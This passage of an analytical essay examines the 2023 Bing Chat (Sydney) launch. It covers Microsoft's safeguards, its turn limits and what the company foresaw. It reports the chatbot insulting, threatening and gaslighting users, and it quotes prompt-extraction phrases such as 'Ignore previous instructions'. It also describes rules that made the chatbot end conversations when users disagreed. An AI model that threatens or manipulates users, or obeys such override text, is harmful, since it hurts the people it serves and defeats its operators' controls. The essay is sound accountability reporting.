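Microsoft also restricted what the chatbot would talk about. Willison noted that by 17 February, Bing was answering questions about itself with "I’m sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation". The Post's second article, reprinted in The Day, says the chatbot became defensive and abruptly ended a conversation when a reporter called it Sydney. O'Brien reported that Microsoft had instructed the chatbot to avoid tough questions. Microsoft also revised the metaprompt, telling the chatbot to end a conversation if it disagreed with the user and not to discuss life, existence or sentience.

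These rules targeted the kinds of exchange that had gone wrong. A rule against Bing discussing itself could have stopped the reply to von Hagen at the first message, which no turn limit could do. A rule about disagreement could have ended the argument over the year as soon as the user objected, but the user would still have left with the wrong date.

The new rules also caused problems. People have good reason to want to know how a chatbot works or what it does with their messages, and a chatbot that ends the conversation when a user disagrees is hard to correct. Microsoft seems to have decided that it had gone too far. In an update from about the beginning of March, it said it had changed some behaviours that "unnecessarily constrained responses" or made them seem "defensive or adversarial". The same update added a counter with coloured lights below each reply so users could see how many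 turns they had left.

### Did the limits work, and what did they cost?

Users complained about the limit at once. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* described a backlash on social media, and Microsoft acknowledged on 21 February that many people wanted longer chats back, partly to search more effectively. The limit restricted a use that Microsoft had promoted at the launch, when it showed people refining a travel plan over several exchanges. After the fifth turn, someone planning a trip would have to enter their dates, budget and children's ages again.

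The limit on turns mostly burdened people who had done nothing to provoke the chatbot. At least one conversation in ten ran past the limit, and few of those can have been hostile if Microsoft was right that there were only a handful of bad cases. This was reasonable for an emergency measure lasting a few days, because Microsoft did not yet understand the problem and was admitting new users quickly. The limit was also simple to apply and more reliable than the other safeguards. It was certain to take effect, whereas the chatbot might not have followed a new rule in the metaprompt.

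The limits' effect on hostile replies is much harder to judge. Reports of long, emotional conversations became rarer after 17 February, but Microsoft introduced the cap and the new restrictions on subjects at the same time. Journalists also had less reason to write about the chatbot's emotional replies once the story was old. Some rudeness remained. On 1 May, when conversations could run to at least 20 turns, OnMSFT's *Bing Chat is still showing its ‘rude personality’ even with restrictions* (2023) reported that a Reddit user had found the chatbot impolite.

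Microsoft gave reasons for raising the limits but no measurements. Mehdi wrote on 8 March that "steady progress with quality of experience" had given the company confidence to raise them further. In April, Microsoft said it had limited turns to address conversational drift and was still looking at other approaches. It did not report how common drift was before or after it introduced the limits.

Microsoft had the means to test whether the cap itself reduced hostility. It kept records of conversations, had software that could label them, and was already testing new features on randomly chosen accounts. It could have given some users five turns and others ten, then compared how often the chatbot became hostile at each turn. If total hostility had fallen but stayed the same in the first five turns, the cap would explain the drop. If hostility had also fallen in the first five turns, the new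 rules or further training would be the more likely cause.

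## How far had Microsoft foreseen the failures?

Before the launch, Microsoft warned publicly that its technology could make false claims, and it told the first users that they might see offensive content. It did not warn them that the chatbot might become hostile without provocation, declare its love for them or behave worse as a chat went on. But Microsoft had already received at least one complaint of such hostility. On 23 November 2022, 76 days before the launch, a user in India wrote on its support forum that a chatbot called "Sidney" had become abusive.

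The date of each document matters here, because a company can describe a risk clearly once newspapers have reported it.

### What Microsoft wrote before the failures

In his essay of 2 February 2023, Brad Smith called stereotypes and convincing falsehoods "well-known risks". He also expected some people to use AI to spread false information and undermine democracy. He came closest to anticipating the chatbot's emotional failures when he hoped that AI would improve people's mental health "instead of gradually eroding it". He listed this among several aims for society, including better education and cleaner energy, and did not connect it with chatbots.

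In its guide for preview users, from about the time of the launch, Microsoft asked people to report harmful replies, but it also gave advice that led them towards the conditions in which the chatbot later failed. It told them to ask questions "as if you were talking to a person" and suggested asking "What are your limitations?" Questions about the chatbot itself set off most of the published failures. Microsoft also told users to let Bing know when they didn't get the answer they wanted and to give it more context, which is roughly what the user in the *Avatar* argument did.

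One of the sample prompts asked for a ten-question pop culture quiz, with the questions asked one at a time and each answer held back until the user had guessed. That takes 11 turns, one for the request and ten for the guesses. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited chats to five turns. The guide's writers clearly weren't expecting a limit that low, though they may not have known everything the testers knew.

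The hidden instructions that Kevin Liu extracted on 8 February also date from before the worst failures became public. In one respect they are better evidence of what Microsoft foresaw than the essay or the guide, because Microsoft did not write them for the public. They contained no rule against insulting users, so Microsoft had left hostility out of the chatbot's rules as well as its public warnings.

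### What changed in the later versions

Microsoft's main account of the safeguards, *The new Bing*, is marked "Last updated April 2023", so an earlier version probably existed. A version from launch week would show which safeguards were in the original plan. The April version is less useful for this because it lists measures from before and after the launch together.

The limit on turns, however, was clearly a response to the failures, although it appears in the same list as the waitlist and the filters. Microsoft wrote that it had learned about conversational drift "during the preview period". It also wrote that it was expanding its tests to cover new issues from the preview, but it did not name them. Its description of drift was mild and gave no sign that the chatbot had threatened anyone.

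Microsoft's *The basics of Copilot in Bing* (2024), the February 2024 version of the same document, repeats most of the April text. The main differences are in how Microsoft described the release and in sections on new features:

| Subject | April 2023 | February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main term | "Harms" | "Risks" |
| Release | Preview with a waitlist | Phased release, with limited access for people who don't sign in |
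| What Microsoft measured | Jailbreaks, harmful content, ungrounded content | The same three examples |
| Ungrounded answers | Warning about weak topics and a promise to explore further remedies | Same warning, without the promise |
| Long chats | Limit on turns, with other approaches under study | The same |
| New sections | None | Blurred faces in images, added detail for ambiguous messages, custom chatbots, control of Windows settings |

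The change from "harms" to "risks" makes little practical difference. More telling is that Microsoft added little about the failures in ten months. It still based its warning about weak topics on "early evaluations" and gave the same examples. It did not add elections, although AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics had told the company about Bing's election errors the previous autumn. It still wrote that it was evaluating other ways to reduce drift, but did not describe any.

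### The failures one by one

The table compares each failure with what Microsoft had written about it by launch day.

| Failure | Named beforehand? | Safeguard meant to prevent it | What happened | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | Yes | Grounding, links, warnings | Wrong company figures in the launch demonstration | A plan for more search data, a choice of answer styles |
| Disclosed instructions | Yes, in the metaprompt | Confidentiality rule | A student extracted the rules a day after the launch | Liu's first method stopped working |
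| Hostility | Only as "offensive" or "inappropriate" content | Filters, instruction to be positive | Insults and threats | Rules against discussing itself or continuing a disagreement |
| Declarations of love | No | None specific | The chatbot told a journalist to leave his wife | Limit on turns, rule against discussing sentience |
| Worse replies in long chats | No | None specific | Repetition and emotional replies | Limit on turns |

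Microsoft foresaw false claims better than the other failures, and had worked out how to measure them by November 2022. It still chose company earnings as an example for the launch, and two months later it listed them among Bing's weak subjects. The company knew that the model invented facts, but apparently it either did not know which questions were most likely to make it do so or did not tell the people preparing the demonstration.

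Microsoft also expected people to try to extract the hidden instructions, since one of them was to refuse such requests. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*, users typed simple commands such as "Ignore previous instructions" or told the chatbot it was in a developer mode. Microsoft's testers had probably tried similar commands, because the company measured jailbreaks. The disclosure did little damage in itself. It was harder to predict that the chatbot would search the web for Marvin von Hagen, find that he had published its rules and threaten him.

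In the case of hostility, Microsoft seems to have looked for the wrong kind of problem. Microsoft wrote in the guide that it had taken steps to stop the chatbot "from engaging on potentially harmful topics", but the chatbot turned hostile over a harmless one, a film's release date. The harm came from how the chatbot treated the user, which can happen whatever the subject.

None of the three early texts mentions that the chatbot might declare its love for someone. Microsoft's ethicists recorded their worry about users' dependence on the chatbot only after the launch.

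Failures in long chats would have been the easiest to guard against. Microsoft limited the number of turns two days after it first wrote publicly about the problem, so the limit was evidently not hard to build. Microsoft could have launched Bing with a limit of five or ten turns and raised it as the results came in. Users would have lost some useful conversations, but they lost those anyway when the limit was introduced in February, after the chatbot had already upset people.

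### The complaints about "Sidney"

The day after the launch, Jordi Ribas, the executive in charge of Bing, told the Associated Press that Sydney was an early prototype that Microsoft had tried in India and other smaller markets. He said there had not been enough time to erase the name from the system before the launch. The interview is quoted in a reader's comment on a newsletter post by Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry.

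The complaint drew wide attention on 20 February, when Ben Schmidt of the mapping company Nomic posted about it on Mastodon. The user, Deepa Gupta, had written it a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Mollman, Gupta said the chatbot "became rude" after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are alone and powerless." It called the idea of sharing screenshots "a futile and desperate attempt".

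Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* describes Gupta swearing at the chatbot and threatening it as the argument went on. That may have made the replies worse, but it doesn't excuse them, and a company should expect some users to lose their temper.

Semafor reported that another user on the forum wanted the chatbot "removed or fixed completely". The customer service representative who answered did not seem to know about the chatbot, which Microsoft was already testing on the public, and asked, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?"

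Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, and Microsoft did not comment when the magazine asked about them. Marcus at first suspected a hoax but changed his mind. The date makes a hoax unlikely, since few people outside Microsoft had heard of Sydney in November 2022 and nobody could have copied conversations that took place the following February. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, noted the same arguing and gaslighting as in the later cases. He added in July 2025 that the forum had gone offline but an archived copy of the thread survived.

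Microsoft gave several answers about the tests:

| Date | Who answered | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2023 | Ribas | Sydney was an early prototype, tried in India and other smaller markets |
| February 2023 | Mikhail Parakhin, the executive over advertising and web services | It ran in several markets for a year, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type" |
| February 2023 | Parakhin, later | His team had apparently missed some cases |
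| February 2023 | A spokesperson | It used earlier models, and testing began "more than a year ago" |
| February 2023 | Caitlin Roulston, director of communications | It used earlier models, and testing began in India in late 2020 |
| June 2024 | Frank Shaw, a spokesperson | The tests in India used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model |

Most of these answers are compatible. The vaguer date that a spokesperson gave Futurism fits Roulston's. Only Parakhin had to correct himself. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not revealing the tests at first. That is a little unfair given Ribas's interview, although Ribas was explaining a name and did not mention complaints.

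Parakhin's first answer may explain how the team missed the problem. He called the problem a "genuine surprise" and wrote that the team had focused on accuracy, responsible AI issues and security. Hostility could have counted as a responsible AI issue, but Microsoft's published list of measured harms did not include it. If staff sorting feedback into those categories saw Gupta's message, they could have filed it as a general complaint.

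### Did the tests in India use GPT-4?

If the chatbot in India ran on GPT-4, Microsoft had seen the model behind Bing Chat abuse a member of the public. If it ran on an older or different model, Microsoft could reasonably have hoped GPT-4 would behave better.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said in a June 2024 New York Times article, republished by the NZ Herald, that some OpenAI employees believed Microsoft had quietly tested a version of GPT-4 in India in 2022. People had told him that Microsoft did this without approval from the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was "acting strangely toward users" and did nothing to stop the wider release.

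Shaw denied this. He said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023 and that a predecessor to the safety board had approved it. Eight months earlier, Microsoft had written that the board's procedures dated from 2021 and that the board had reviewed GPT-4. Both accounts could be true if the board changed its form or name, but Microsoft has not explained the difference. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* gave Kokotajlo's allegation little weight, noting that it was his only specific complaint in the article and rested on what "some employees believed".

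A 2025 book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey drew on insiders' accounts of why OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract, Altman had not told the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the joint safety committee. He had also told them that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, but one director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. Business Today (2025) described the unapproved test as a pivotal moment in the directors' loss of trust.

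The allegation came up in court in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into Bing in India before the safety board had evaluated it, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). Campbell did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but wanted the companies "to set strong precedents" while the stakes were still low. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman. The case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't show who was right about India. The New Yorker's investigation that year reached the same conclusion as Campbell.

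Several accounts now contradict Microsoft's one denial, but they may not be independent. Kokotajlo and Campbell both worked at OpenAI, and the insiders who spoke to Hagey may have heard the same reports inside the company. Campbell's evidence carries more weight than Kokotajlo's because Campbell testified under oath, but Campbell could still have sincerely repeated a mistake.

Microsoft's earlier answers are consistent with either version. Roulston said that the company began testing Sydney on earlier models in late 2020, but did not say which model Sydney was using two years later. Microsoft had GPT-4 by the summer of 2022, so it could have switched before Gupta's conversation. The chatbot told Gupta, "You are wasting your time and energy", and told the user in the *Avatar* argument, "You are wasting my time and yours." The similar wording suggests that the same model may have written both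 replies, but two different models could also write similar lines if Microsoft had given them similar instructions.

Even if Shaw is right, the complaint was useful evidence. A different model with the same name, made by the same company for the same search engine, would have shown the same fault months earlier. That would have given Microsoft reason to suspect its own instructions or training, and to check whether the fault had carried over to GPT-4.

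### Could Microsoft have found the problem in a laboratory?

Kevin Scott told Kevin Roose that conversations like Roose's would be impossible to discover in a lab. Yusuf Mehdi told Axios, more modestly, "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab" (quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*).

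There are good reasons to think Microsoft could not have foreseen the specific failures. Standard tests did not cover declarations of love, and a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next. In a deposition that Lopatto (2026) covered live, Toner called making AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry" and said there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety. The one relevant complaint is also easy to find after the event, when everyone knows which name to search for. Natasha Crampton said after the launch that Microsoft had known new challenges would emerge and had therefore planned a gradual release, which is a sensible approach for a company that expects problems it can't predict.

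Crampton described the early users as "a small group", but more than a million people had access within 15 days. Expecting unspecified surprises is also a weak kind of foresight, since that expectation would be correct for almost any new product.

Gupta's complaint also made the problem much easier to find. A tester who had never heard of it might need tens of thousands of conversations to come across a rare hostile reply. A tester with Gupta's account could simply repeat the argument. Suppose one attempt in ten produced abuse. The chance of seeing it at least once in 30 attempts would be:

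1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

At ten minutes each, the 30 attempts would take five hours. If only one attempt in 100 produced abuse, 300 attempts would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These figures are invented, but Microsoft already had software that could play the user, so even 300 attempts were within its means. The tests might still have produced no abuse if the newer chatbot behaved differently, and that result would have been reassuring.

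The tests in India also weaken the argument for learning from the public. Satya Nadella said developers had to align AI with human preferences "out in the world", which is where these tests took place. A member of the public found the fault and reported it on Microsoft's website, but Microsoft did not act on the report.

### Did Microsoft know and launch anyway?

Some critics go further and say that Microsoft ignored the warning. The Decoder raised this possibility soon after the failures, along with the more generous view that society has to take part in developing AI. It wrote that Microsoft had almost nothing to lose and a lot to gain from a hasty release, because Google had far more of the search market to protect.

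OpenAI may have given Microsoft a more direct warning than Gupta's. Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023) cites a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing. Microsoft reportedly went ahead despite warnings that reducing the "inaccurate and strange responses" might take time. If this is accurate, the company's closest partner had told it to expect odd behaviour as well as factual errors. Kokotajlo's account would strengthen the case further, because it implies that reports of Bing's strange behaviour had reached people whose job was to review the model.

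Both accounts came out after the failures, when OpenAI's staff had a reason to distance themselves from Bing. "Strange" could mean anything from repetition to threats. Kokotajlo was passing on what others had told him, and Microsoft denies the central claim.

Semafor took a position between the two, arguing that executives could be forgiven for not reading a few forum posts, but not for forgetting that chatbots tend to misbehave when users provoke them. Microsoft had seen this happen with its chatbot Tay. Semafor's argument is persuasive about the general risk of abuse, but less so about the cases in which the user was polite.

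The public evidence points more to carelessness than to recklessness. Microsoft had a written description of the hostility 11 weeks before the launch, but Parakhin's admission suggests that his team did not connect it with the product they were about to release. Records showing that a senior manager had read Gupta's complaint, or that the safety board had discussed such reports, would justify a charge of recklessness.

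### What outsiders still cannot check

Microsoft has described its safeguards at length but has published few of the records that would show how well they worked. The missing records include:

- Bing's Impact Assessment, and any Sensitive Uses review of the chatbot
- the testers' findings, including how long their chats were and whether any tester saw the chatbot turn hostile
- defect rates at the launch, and before and after the limit on turns
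- the model that ran in India in November 2022, the number of complaints about it and who read them
- the date and outcome of the joint board's review of the GPT-4 version in Bing

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed list of successful attacks could help future attackers and user feedback may contain private information. Neither reason applies to the name of a model that Microsoft stopped using years ago, or to a count of complaints.

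In July 2023, Microsoft promised an annual report on its responsible AI work, and it published the first in May 2024. Outsiders can learn much more from these reports about how Microsoft reviews its products now than about what it knew in February 2023. If Microsoft described the Bing launch in as much detail as the 2025 report describes the Copilot Voice review, that could settle several of the questions above.

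Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, which answers an international questionnaire for AI developers, has a similar limit. It explains that the company's impact assessment process includes guidance on "unsupported uses", meaning foreseeable uses for which a team has not designed or evaluated its system. Chatting to Bing for amusement, which Microsoft admitted it had not fully envisioned, was arguably one of these. Bing's own assessment would show whether anyone on the team had considered it.
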